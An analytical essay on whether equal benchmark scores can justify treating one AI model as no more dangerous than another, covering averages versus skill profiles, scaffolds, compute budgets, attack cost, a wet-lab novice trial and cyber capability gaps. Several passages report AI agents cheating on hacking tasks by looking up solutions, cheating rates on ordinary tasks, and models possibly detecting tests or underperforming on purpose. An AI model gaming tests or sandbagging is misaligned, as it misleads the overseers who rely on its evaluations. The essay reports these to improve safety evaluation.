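Even while the limits were in force, xAI used its discretion in applying them. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's explanation that Grok Code Fast 1's MASK results raised no serious concerns because the model was meant for coding. The rule had no exception for coding models, and a limit fixed in advance doesn't restrain a company that can waive it afterwards.

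G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has an explicit equivalence rule. As METR quotes it, G42 presumes that its model is below a danger threshold if it does worse on relevant open-source benchmarks than another organisation's model that evaluators have found to be "definitively below" the threshold. Unlike the EU Code, the rule doesn't require access to the other model's internals. It doesn't specify whether G42's model has to score lower on every benchmark or only on average, and a model could meet one of these standards but not the other.

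METR's template removes that ambiguity. A model must score below a set limit on every listed benchmark, including tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming, biology and hacking, and the developer must not have specially trained it on chemical or biological data. If any of these conditions is not met, the developer has to start more intensive evaluations. METR lets each company set the limits, but recommends that those for dangerous domains be well below the scores of human experts and of leading models from early 2024.

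### A proposal for two triggers

In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren (2025) proposes combining two kinds of trigger to decide which models the EU should classify as posing systemic risk. Vanschoren is an outside expert, and the recommendations aren't the Commission's position. The problem is similar to deciding equivalence, because in both cases a test that takes few resources determines which models get one that takes many.

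Vanschoren argues that high capability doesn't always mean high risk, and that a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous in a particular way. There are therefore two triggers. The first is high general capability, measured on a set of benchmarks. The second is a harmful tendency that shows up on safety benchmarks, which test directly for behavior such as helping with cyberattacks.

Vanschoren would apply the tests in two stages to save money. Every model would first take the general benchmarks and some quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. A model with low general scores and no warning signs on the quick tests would usually need no further safety testing, unless it was designed for or used in a sensitive field. The other models would then take targeted tests for weapons, cyberattacks and the remaining risks.

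The first stage would miss some models that Vanschoren is worried about. A general-purpose model with modest overall scores and unusual skill in virology would show no warning signs on tests of manipulation and loss of control, so evaluators would never run the biology tests on it. Adding a short biology test and a short hacking test to the first stage would catch many such models with little extra work.

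### What an average can hide

The benchmark table in Google DeepMind's August 2026 model card for Gemini 3.7 Flash includes two models with similar overall scores but very different strengths. The overall score, in the first row, is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
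| Composite index | 52 | 56 | 55 |
| HLE-Verified (expert academic questions) | 51.2% | 53.6% | 31.0% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 17.0% | 30.4% | 10.7% |
| DeepSWE (long programming tasks) | 48.6% | 65.3% | 53.8% |
| Agent's Last Exam (desktop computer tasks) | 24.2% | 26.3% | 33.3% |
| BioMysteryBench (bioinformatics), hard questions | 41.2% | 43.5% | 34.1% |
| LABBench2 (biology research tasks) | 76.1% | 82.1% | 80.1% |

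Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 are one point apart on the index but almost 23 points apart on HLE-Verified. Gemini succeeds nearly three times as often on AutomationBench, while Sonnet 5 is seven points ahead on Agent's Last Exam. Differences in tools or settings may account for part of these gaps, but probably not all.

The older Gemini 3.6 Flash shows even more clearly that strengths and weaknesses can cancel out in a total score. It is three points below Sonnet 5 on the index, so a developer could claim, without relying on any margin, that it is no more capable than Sonnet 5. Yet it is 20 points ahead on HLE-Verified and seven points ahead on the hard bioinformatics questions. These are general benchmarks, and none of the differences shows that any of the models is dangerous, but strengths and weaknesses in dangerous skills would cancel out in the same way.

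The more benchmarks an average includes, the larger the difference it can hide on any one of them. Suppose an index is the plain average of ten benchmarks and the margin is 3 points. A candidate that ties with the reference on nine benchmarks can score 30 points higher on the tenth and still pass. If it scores 5 points lower on each of the nine, it can score 75 points higher on the tenth.

### One benchmark can also be a mixture

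Keeping benchmarks separate doesn't fully solve the problem, because a single benchmark can combine several abilities. To identify them, BenchMIRT uses multidimensional item response theory, which estimates several abilities for each model instead of one, and how much each question depends on each ability. Ai2 didn't specify which abilities each benchmark was supposed to measure. The analysis found two main dimensions, general reasoning and safety, every time Ai2 ran it.

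Most benchmarks measured roughly what their makers intended, but some didn't. BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes. In one question, a grandfather and grandson try to book an Uber, and the model has to keep track of who is who and avoid assumptions about age. BBQ scores correlate at 0.85 with general reasoning and almost not at all with safety, so a low score may just mean that the model misread the questions.

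WildJailbreak has 2,000 harmful prompts that a model should refuse and 250 harmless ones that it should answer. If every prompt counts equally, a model that refuses everything gets 2,000 out of 2,250. A model that answers all the harmless prompts but also complies with 250 of the harmful ones gets the same score. Ai2 found that the harmful prompts mostly measure safety and the harmless ones lean towards measuring general reasoning, a difference that the combined score obscures.

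BenchMIRT can't show whether models that are better at one dangerous skill are also better at others. Its dimensions depend on the 16 benchmarks that Ai2 chose. Only one of these, WMDP, tests dangerous knowledge, with biology, chemistry and hacking combined, so a model that was excellent at one subject and poor at the others could look ordinary. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a different set of safety benchmarks and found three factors instead of two. All the models in Ai2's study date from March 2025 or earlier.

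The plain average did slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models on questions that Ai2 held back. BenchMIRT was better at predicting whether a given model would answer a given question correctly. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a method that used only the model's overall score on the benchmark. So an average may be enough to rank models, but a more detailed profile helps predict whether a model can do a particular thing. Ai2 warns that the same detail could help someone remove the most informative safety questions and leave a weaker test that an unsafe model could pass.

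### Measuring a profile

Another weakness of a profile of benchmark scores is that each score depends on how hard the questions are. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Nature, 2026) tries to avoid this by rating the questions first. The researchers described 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences and understanding other minds, with levels from 0 to 5 or more. GPT-4o used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample of the questions its ratings agreed well with those of a five-person panel.

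The researchers measure a model's ability on one scale by taking the questions that place their highest demand on that scale and finding the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time. For knowledge of natural sciences, this level is 4.3 for Llama-3.1-405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. The model got 62% of those questions right. Adding many copies of the hardest questions to the test would push that percentage below 40%, but the ability score would still be 4.3. The score also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, unlike an estimate from ordinary item response theory (IRT).

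The method can explain a failure as well as predict it. In the researchers' example, a model has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task requires levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model has more than enough of the third ability, but it will probably fail because its second ability is two levels too low. In an average, the surplus would offset the shortfall.

Across 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on model size, while models trained to reason at length were better at logic, mathematics and learning new concepts. The candidate for equivalence is often a smaller model with newer training, so it could match the average score of a larger, older reference model because its better reasoning makes up for its weaker knowledge.

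The current 18 scales are too broad for a safety case. One scale covers all the natural sciences, so it can't separate virology from astronomy. The questions are also text only. The method allows new scales, and evaluators would have to write them for skills such as developing exploits or troubleshooting laboratory work.

### Four rules for comparing profiles

To compare two profiles, evaluators need a rule for deciding whether the candidate is close enough to the reference. Imagine a reference model, Stork, and three candidates, all tested on four skills needed to make a weapon. The margin is 3 points, and a model can take a novice through the whole process only if it scores at least 50 in every skill.

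| | Stork (reference) | Lark | Finch | Swift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 60 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| Design | 40 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Laboratory methods | 60 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Troubleshooting | 40 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Average | 50 | 40 | 47.5 | 50 |
| Distance from Stork | 0 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Weakest skill | 40 | 30 | 20 | 50 |

Stork can't complete the process because it falls short in design and troubleshooting. Lark is 10 points weaker than Stork at everything. Finch is very good at planning and bad at design. Swift is mediocre at everything, but it is the only one of the four that can complete the process.

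**Weighted average.** Let C_i and R_i be the candidate's and the reference's scores in skill i, and w_i the weight of that skill, with the weights adding up to 1. The candidate passes if

Σ w_i (C_i − R_i) ≤ m

With equal weights, all three candidates pass, including Swift. Giving design and troubleshooting more than 65% of the combined weight would make Swift fail, because Stork lacks those skills. But another reference model would lack other skills, so no single set of weights works for every comparison. A developer who chose the weights after seeing the scores could get either result.

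**No skill higher.** The candidate passes only if C_i ≤ R_i + m for every skill, which is close to the EU Code's test. Lark passes, and Finch and Swift fail. Evaluators can use this rule without knowing how the skills combine into an attack. If Stork scores more than 3 points below the level an attack needs in some skill, any candidate that passes is also below that level.

If a model must pass on every skill, a developer has to evaluate Finch in full because of its planning score, even though Finch is further from completing the process than Stork is. This requirement also reduces statistical power, so the tests need more questions.

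The rule also works only if the skills are divided finely enough. If evaluators had combined planning with design, and laboratory methods with troubleshooting, Stork and Swift would both have scored 50 on each pair, and Swift would have passed. Comparing models by broad domain, such as "biology", can therefore hide differences between them, just as an average can.

**Distance between profiles.** The usual measure is

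d = √Σ(C_i − R_i)²

A natural limit would be 6, the distance of a model that differs from Stork by 3 points in each skill, and all three candidates exceed it. No other limit would work either, because none could separate Lark from Swift, which are both exactly 20 from Stork. Lark is that far away because it is worse at everything, and Swift because it has gained the skills that Stork lacked. The formula squares the differences, so a weakness adds as much distance as a strength of the same size.

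That makes distance a poor fit for the claim that a candidate is no more capable. It fits two-sided equivalence much better.

Counting only the skills in which the candidate is ahead reduces Lark's distance to 0. It leaves Swift at about 14 and Finch at 20, so Swift, the more dangerous of the two, still looks closer to Stork. Measures that compare only the shape of two profiles are worse for this purpose. They can't distinguish Stork from Lark, or from a model 30 points better than Stork at every skill, because all three profiles have the same shape.

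**The skills a harm pathway needs.** If q_i is the level of skill i that the process needs, a model can complete it only if C_i ≥ q_i for every skill. To clear a candidate with some room for error, evaluators require at least one skill to fall short by more than the margin:

min(C_i − q_i) < −m

Lark and Finch pass, and only Swift fails.

| Rule | Lark | Finch | Swift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average no more than 3 points higher | pass | pass | pass |
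| No skill more than 3 points higher | pass | fail | fail |
| Distance of 6 or less | fail | fail | fail |
| At least one necessary skill more than 3 points short | pass | pass | fail |

Some companies already think about risk in this way. According to METR's review, Google DeepMind defined its critical capability levels as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model needs to cause severe harm by the main foreseeable routes. xAI worked with biosecurity specialists to identify critical steps in making a biological or chemical weapon, such as planning, getting round supply controls and obtaining materials. xAI uses this list to decide what its filters should block, but evaluators could also use it to choose which scores to compare.

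The pathway rule gives the right answer for all three invented candidates, but I built the example so that the necessary levels were known.

In practice, evaluators have to estimate those levels, and there may be several routes to the same harm, each of which needs its own check. In December 2025, xAI was still trying to identify usable critical steps for cyberattacks.

The answer also depends on who is using the model. Someone who can already handle design and troubleshooting needs help only with planning and laboratory methods, and all four models score at least 50 in both. Even Stork meets the threshold for that user, so its below-threshold result applies only to novices.

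Skills may not have sharp thresholds either. Suppose each score is the chance of completing a step, and one failure ends the attempt. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all four is the product of the scores. This is 5.8% for Stork and 6.3% for Swift, which makes Swift barely more dangerous. The overall scores on Anthropic's long-form virology tasks are also products of the scores for their parts. Multiplying suits an agent that works alone and gets one attempt, but a threshold may suit a person who can check each step and try again.

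### When does a separate score add anything?

Profiles need more data than averages, because only some of the questions test each skill. A score based on 20 biology questions may be so noisy that the total score predicts a model's biology ability better than the biology score does. In 2008, Shelby Haberman, a statistician at the Educational Testing Service, proposed a way to check for this.

Haberman's criterion compares two ways of estimating a test taker's true subscore, their long-run average on that part of the test. One uses the observed subscore and the other uses the observed total. The subscore adds value if it gives the smaller average squared error, which happens when

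rel(s) > ρ² × rel(x)

Here rel(s) and rel(x) are the reliabilities of the subscore and the total, meaning the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences rather than chance. The correlation between the true subscore and the true total is ρ.

Suppose the biology subscore has a reliability of 0.60, the total has a reliability of 0.90, and their true scores correlate at 0.95. The right-hand side is then 0.95² × 0.90, or about 0.81, which is more than 0.60, so the total estimates biology ability better than the subscore does. If the correlation were 0.70, the right-hand side would be about 0.44, and the biology subscore would be worth reporting. At a correlation of 0.95, evaluators would need about 58 biology questions of the same quality, instead of 20, for the subscore to do as well as the total.

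For a safety case, this criterion is more useful for showing when a test is too short than for deciding when to ignore a skill, because it minimises the average error over a group of models. If 99 models have the biology ability their totals suggest and one has had extra training in virology, the total may be more accurate than the biology score on average but badly wrong about that model. A developer whose biology score fails the criterion should add biology questions before relying on the total.

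### Using a single score as a screen

A single score works best as a screen when the candidate is a long way from danger. Suppose evaluators use a general index to predict scores on a biology test, the correlation is 0.89, as it was in size between general reasoning and WMDP, and biology scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The typical error of the prediction is

15 × √(1 − 0.89²) ≈ 6.8 points

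If the errors follow a bell curve, the predicted score must be about 11 points below the danger threshold for the true score to have only a 5% chance of exceeding it. A small model far behind the frontier could easily meet that condition, but a candidate that nearly matches a reference just below the threshold could not.

The calculation is also valid only if the candidate resembles the models used to measure the correlation. Models specially trained in biology or hacking don't, so METR's template excludes those with special biological training from its lighter rules. Similarly, Gemini 3.8 Flash couldn't have been cleared on a general score, because Google trained it in cybersecurity.

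Screening only requires the index to rank models in roughly the right order. A margin also requires a 2-point gap to represent the same difference in capability everywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't meet this requirement, because the size of its gaps depends on the curve that Epoch AI assumes between capability and scores. Other curves can fit the data about as well and give different gaps, so a developer who promises to stay "within 2 points" hasn't promised to stay within a fixed amount of capability.

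If a developer can skip every test of dangerous capabilities because a model's general score is low, nothing later in the process would reveal a dangerous capability that the score missed. Developers should therefore also run a short test in each dangerous domain, even when the general score is low.

A developer needs the whole profile when the candidate is close to the reference, when either model is near a threshold, or when the candidate has had special training in a dangerous field. It also needs the whole profile when the comparison decides which safeguards a model gets, because a filter for biology questions doesn't block help with hacking. In these cases, the "no skill higher" rule is the safer default if the skills are narrow enough. If a candidate like Finch fails it, the developer can still argue that the model lacks a skill every known pathway requires, but the developer should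 have to name that skill and show that the model's users couldn't easily supply it.

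## Do equal scores mean equal danger?

Two models can get the same score on every skill in a profile and still differ in how dangerous they are. Each score depends on the prompts, tools and computing budget the evaluators used, and an attacker may use different ones. The scores also don't measure how much each attempt costs or whether good answers would help a real person do harm.

### How far do scores move with the test conditions?

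*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on the same 139 tasks, which involve browsing the web, reading files and running code. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, has the model alternate between reasoning and acting. Another splits the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three-role scaffold, excluding runs spoiled by a software fault. GPT-5.5's best and worst scaffolds were only 6 points apart. ReAct also used different browsing tools, so the scaffold's structure may not explain all of Claude's 28-point difference.

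In Starace's figures, Gemini 3.1 Pro also scores about 13 points higher than Opus 4.7 with ReAct but about 9 points lower with the three-role scaffold, so a developer could put either model ahead by choosing the scaffold. This reversal disappears if the spoiled runs count as failures. Starace also cites a study of 33 scaffolds in which scores shifted but the order of the models stayed stable.

But the size of the gap, which is what matters for an equivalence margin, can change even when the order doesn't. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by one task out of 15 with each of two scaffolds and by three with a third. With so few tasks, the larger gap could be luck. An identical rerun of Sonnet with one scaffold raised its score from 11 tasks to 13.

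A change in question format can look like a scaffold effect. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that a model scored 90% on a bias benchmark with the answer options shown and 99% on the same questions without them. When the format stayed the same, one of the scaffolds made almost no difference.

Fine-tuning can matter more than any of these. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) reports that training Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, for cybersecurity work raised its success rate on a set of hacking challenges from 2.0% to 7.7%, with one attempt per challenge. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, and two that score the same beforehand may not learn equally fast, so evaluators should give both the same extra training before comparing them.

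Evaluators also have to stop refusals from hiding ability. The UK AI Security Institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which warns that the results don't describe models with safeguards on. Even with safeguards off, a model may refuse some requests because of its training. Counting those refusals separately from failed attempts would show whether a low score reflects a lack of skill.

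Cheating has the opposite effect. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three prompts. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. One way they cheated was by finding a published solution online. Cheating inflated some models' results up to fivefold, so two models with the same pass rate can differ widely in hacking skill. The strictest prompt cut the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when given a warning.

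An earlier check by NIST had found only four cases of agents solving Cybench tasks with answers from the internet, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. Cutting off internet access would prevent this, but it would also remove a tool that real attackers have. Evaluators would do better to leave access on where that is safe, read the logs, and report both the overall pass rate and the share of tasks solved without looked-up answers.

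### Computing budgets

A model's score also depends on how long it is allowed to work. Evaluators usually measure this in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with far larger token budgets than usual and ten runs per task. The models could submit multiple answers, up to a generous limit.

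| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains also differed a lot between models. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, the two oldest models levelled off early and the later ones generally kept improving. This is a problem for claims of equivalence because the reference is usually the older model, so a candidate that ties with it at a small budget could be well ahead at a large one. McFadyen and colleagues also looked at results from ten models on 71 hacking challenges, and all ten were still improving when they reached the budget of 50 million tokens.

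More computing doesn't always raise scores, though. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit its token limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, yet a much larger token budget hardly improved its success rate. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compared higher and lower reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, agent and benchmark, and higher effort gave the same or lower accuracy in 21 of them.

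*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) found a similar pattern when agents trained another model further to improve it, a task closer to automated AI research. On school mathematics, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On harder tasks, the agents stopped improving because they used the extra compute to refine their first strategy instead of finding a better one.

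Evaluators can't assume that the highest setting gives the highest score, or that two models that tie at one budget will tie at another. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at the same budgets across a wide range.

### Which conditions should be the same?

Testing both models under identical conditions makes the comparison fair, but a shared scaffold may suit one model better. Giving each model its own best setup comes closer to what a skilled attacker would do, but the result depends on how much effort the evaluators put into each. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time horizon study and less on the others.

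A reasonable compromise is to compare each model's best result across several scaffolds and prompts, keeping everything else the same. Evaluators should choose each model's best setup on one set of tasks and measure its score on another, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually partly due to luck.

If evaluators can't put equal effort into both models, they should put more into the candidate. For both one-sided claims, underestimating the candidate's capabilities is the dangerous mistake because it can make the candidate look too weak to need full testing or the reference's safeguards, whereas underestimating the reference mostly leads to extra testing or unnecessary safeguards.

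The reference model's original result can also go out of date. Suppose the danger threshold is 50, the reference scored 44, and the candidate counts as equivalent under a 3-point margin. A year later, a better scaffold raises both models' scores by 10 points. They are still equivalent, but both are now over the threshold. Evaluators who rerun only the comparison could miss this, so they also need to retest the reference against the threshold with current methods.

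### Why a cheaper model can be more dangerous

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the candidate and the reference both succeed on 5% of attempts, but the candidate costs a tenth as much per attempt. For the price of one attempt with the reference, an attacker gets ten with the candidate, which raises the chance of at least one success from 5% to about 40%. To match the reference's 5% chance for the same money, the candidate would need to succeed on only about 0.5% of attempts.

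This works only if the attacker can recognise a success. Someone who has ten answers but can't tell which one is right gains little from the extra nine. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests on Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they weren't. Even the 9.3-point gain comes from counting a run as successful if any of its answers was right. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. In cybersecurity, an attacker can often see whether an exploit works, so price matters a lot there.

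The formula also overstates the gain if it uses a model's average score, because some tasks are much harder than others. The fine-tuned model in *Cyber-Zero* solved 7.7% of the challenges with one attempt. The formula predicts 14.8% with two attempts, but the actual figure was 9.6%. Judging by these figures, about 75% of the challenges solved on one attempt were also solved on the other.

Two models with equal scores can therefore improve by very different amounts with repeated attempts. If one model always solves five tasks out of 100 and never solves the rest, while another has a 5% chance of solving each task, both average 5% with one attempt. With ten attempts, the first still solves 5% and the second about 40%. Evaluators need the success rate on each task to tell these models apart.

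### Attempts, money or time?

Evaluators can compare models using the same number of attempts, the same budget or the same amount of time, and this choice can determine which model looks more dangerous. In an invented example, the reference model succeeds on 10% of attempts, and each attempt costs $10 and takes an hour. The candidate model succeeds on 5%, and each attempt costs $1 and takes two hours. All attempts are independent.

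| What is equal | Reference's chance of success | Candidate's chance of success | Suitable threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 10% | 5% | A failure alerts the defenders |
| $20 | 19% | 64% | Criminals run many automated attacks |
| Four hours, one attempt at a time | 34% | 10% | The opportunity will soon close |

Benchmarks usually compare models at an equal number of attempts, but this is appropriate only for modelling attackers who get one chance or very few. Comparing models at equal spending is better for modelling attackers with limited funds and many targets. A government may hardly care about the cost, so evaluators concerned about governments should compare the models at the largest budget the evaluators can afford. McFadyen and colleagues similarly distinguish between using large budgets to show what well-resourced actors could achieve and using small ones to show what is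 within reach of people with fewer resources.

Time matters most when a software maker is about to fix a flaw, or when people will soon notice what a model is doing. But attackers who can run many attempts at once are limited more by money than by time. With $20 to spend in those four hours, they could run all 20 of the candidate's attempts in parallel.

Token counts are a poor substitute for cost. On Starace's easier tasks with ReAct, Sonnet 4.6 cost $0.44 per correct answer and Opus 4.7 cost $0.24. Sonnet's tokens were cheaper, but it used more of them and made more mistakes. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* also found that agents ranked very differently by tokens than by cost, and it warns that prices change often. Two models matched on cost may therefore no longer match after a price cut, even though neither model has changed. A developer who relies on such a match should state the price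 at which it stops holding.

### From a benchmark to a laboratory

Most biology benchmarks test a model's answers, but someone has to act on those answers to cause harm. The laboratory trial with 153 novices is the best public evidence on how much that step matters.

Hong and colleagues chose the trial's models for their results on biology benchmarks, where leading models outperform experts. Yet few participants completed the core steps, and those with models did so no more often than those with only the internet. The models may still have helped without the trial detecting it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, but the actual rates were so low that they estimate the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

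Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In cell culture, 68.8% of the participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After the trial, the researchers combined data from all the tasks and estimated that models make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

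Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why the benchmarks were such a poor guide. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Forty per cent of the participants with models never uploaded a photo. Those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Participants with and without models both rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

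If those explanations are right, virology benchmarks leave out much of what holds novices back. A candidate could tie with the reference on every benchmark and still be much better at noticing a beginner's mistake or explaining what to do next. Newer models may well have improved in these ways, so a newer model could be more dangerous than the reference even if their scores are equal.

Price, however, matters less here than in cybersecurity. The participants could repeat each task as often as they liked, but they ran out of time in the laboratory, and cheaper tokens wouldn't have given them more.

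### When the reference's own effect is uncertain

The candidate's effect in the real world can't be better known than the reference's if the only evidence about the candidate is that their scores are equal. Let H_R be how many times likelier a novice is to succeed with the reference model, and H_C the same figure for the candidate. Then

log H_C = log H_R + δ

where δ is the difference that remains between models with equal scores. If the errors are independent, their variances add up. Take Hong and colleagues' 1.4 as the reference's effect, and suppose that models with equal scores typically differ by about 25% in how much they help. The candidate's interval is then about 0.65 to 3.0, which is wider than the original 0.74 to 2.62. The 25% is a guess, because nobody has measured it.

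Participants in the trial could switch freely among models from three companies, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available partway through, so the trial has no single reference model. Its result describes the whole collection plus internet access, and wouldn't apply to another model just because that model tied with one of them. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their estimate as a worst case.

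Testing equivalence directly on people would be very expensive. Suppose evaluators wanted to show that novices' success rate at cell culture is less than 10 points higher with the candidate than with the reference. If about 69% succeed with either model, evaluators would need roughly 265 people per model for 80% power, using the formula for independent samples. That is more than three times the size of either group in the trial, and cell culture was one of the trial's easier tasks.

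Developers will therefore keep relying on benchmarks, and they should limit their conclusions to what the scores can support. Equal scores can support the claim that there is no known reason to expect more harm from the candidate than from the reference. They can't show that the candidate gives little help in practice unless someone has already shown this for the reference.

### Behaviour and safeguards

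Equally capable models may also differ in how they tend to behave. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, while its close relative Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6%. Two related OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, hardly differed, at 0.8% and 1.1%.

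Successive versions of a model can also differ. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 (confidence interval 1.2% to 7.8%). The intervals are wide, so small differences between models may be noise. Faisal also notes that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private tests to AI developers.

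These pairs show that related models can behave differently, but the models may also differ in capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers pushed models from six families towards opposite tendencies, such as avoiding or seeking risks, and tested them on questions easy enough that ability wasn't the obstacle. Models with similar capabilities then performed differently, in ways the researchers could predict from the tendencies. Capabilities and tendencies together predicted results better than either did alone.

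They also point out that with many propensities, both too much and too little cause failures. Their model gives the chance of success on a task as

P = A / [(1 + e^−a(θ − l)) × (1 + e^−a(u − θ))]

where θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, a sets how sharply success falls outside it, and A scales the peak to 1. A claim that the candidate cheats no more than the reference makes sense, since less cheating is always better. For a tendency such as caution, a one-sided claim could clear a model that is far too reckless, so evaluators need limits in both directions.

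Models may also detect that they are being tested, or underperform on purpose, so two models that match in a careful test may still differ in ordinary use.

Evaluators need to compare safeguards separately, and repeated attempts matter there too. Gray Swan estimates that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons gets past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 1.4% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have about a 13% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 44% chance against Neon. Two models with identical chemistry scores and safeguards this different would not be equally dangerous to release, unless their developers caught most attackers after the first few tries.

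## What have comparisons of cyber ability shown?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to selected defenders, because it was so good at turning software flaws into working attacks. Several groups have since measured how quickly cheaper or open-weight models caught up with it or with slightly older frontier models. Cyber ability is a good test case for equivalence because evaluators have run many of the same models on many tasks and can usually check automatically whether an attack worked. The main open-weight models in these comparisons are Chinese: the GLM series from Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), DeepSeek V4-Pro, and Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI.

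### Four estimates of the gap

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the gap in cyber ability between open-weight and closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

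The estimate comes from two kinds of test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. The second kind is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

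The "4 to 7 months" figure comes from two results for one model, GLM-5.2, and is not a confidence interval. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks but more than seven months behind on The Last Ones, a cyber range. It did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier even when it came out. AISI treats cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them and can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or just can't keep a long plan going.

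The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 that month. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes its cyber capabilities as similar to those of Opus 4.6, which agrees with AISI's result on short tasks. CAISI combines benchmarks by applying the Rasch model to individual tasks. On its scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 100 points higher solves it 64% of the time, and a model 400 points higher solves it 91% of the time.

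Another estimate uses time horizons, the length of task a model completes half the time. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* estimates that the older GLM-5 is 5.7 months behind frontier closed models. According to *Import AI 452*, ten security professionals helped the researchers estimate how long the tasks take people.

The most recent estimate, from 16 October, is in Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. It uses a cyber version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GLM-5.3 scored as high as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes the index as of June, when it combined about 15 sets of cyber tests.

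| Source | Open-weight model | Performed like | Lag | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | 70 short tasks |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | Cyber ranges |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | 70 short tasks |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months | Cyber ranges |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months | Four benchmarks, Rasch model |
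| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | GLM-5 | Earlier closed frontier | 5.7 months | Tasks timed by experts |
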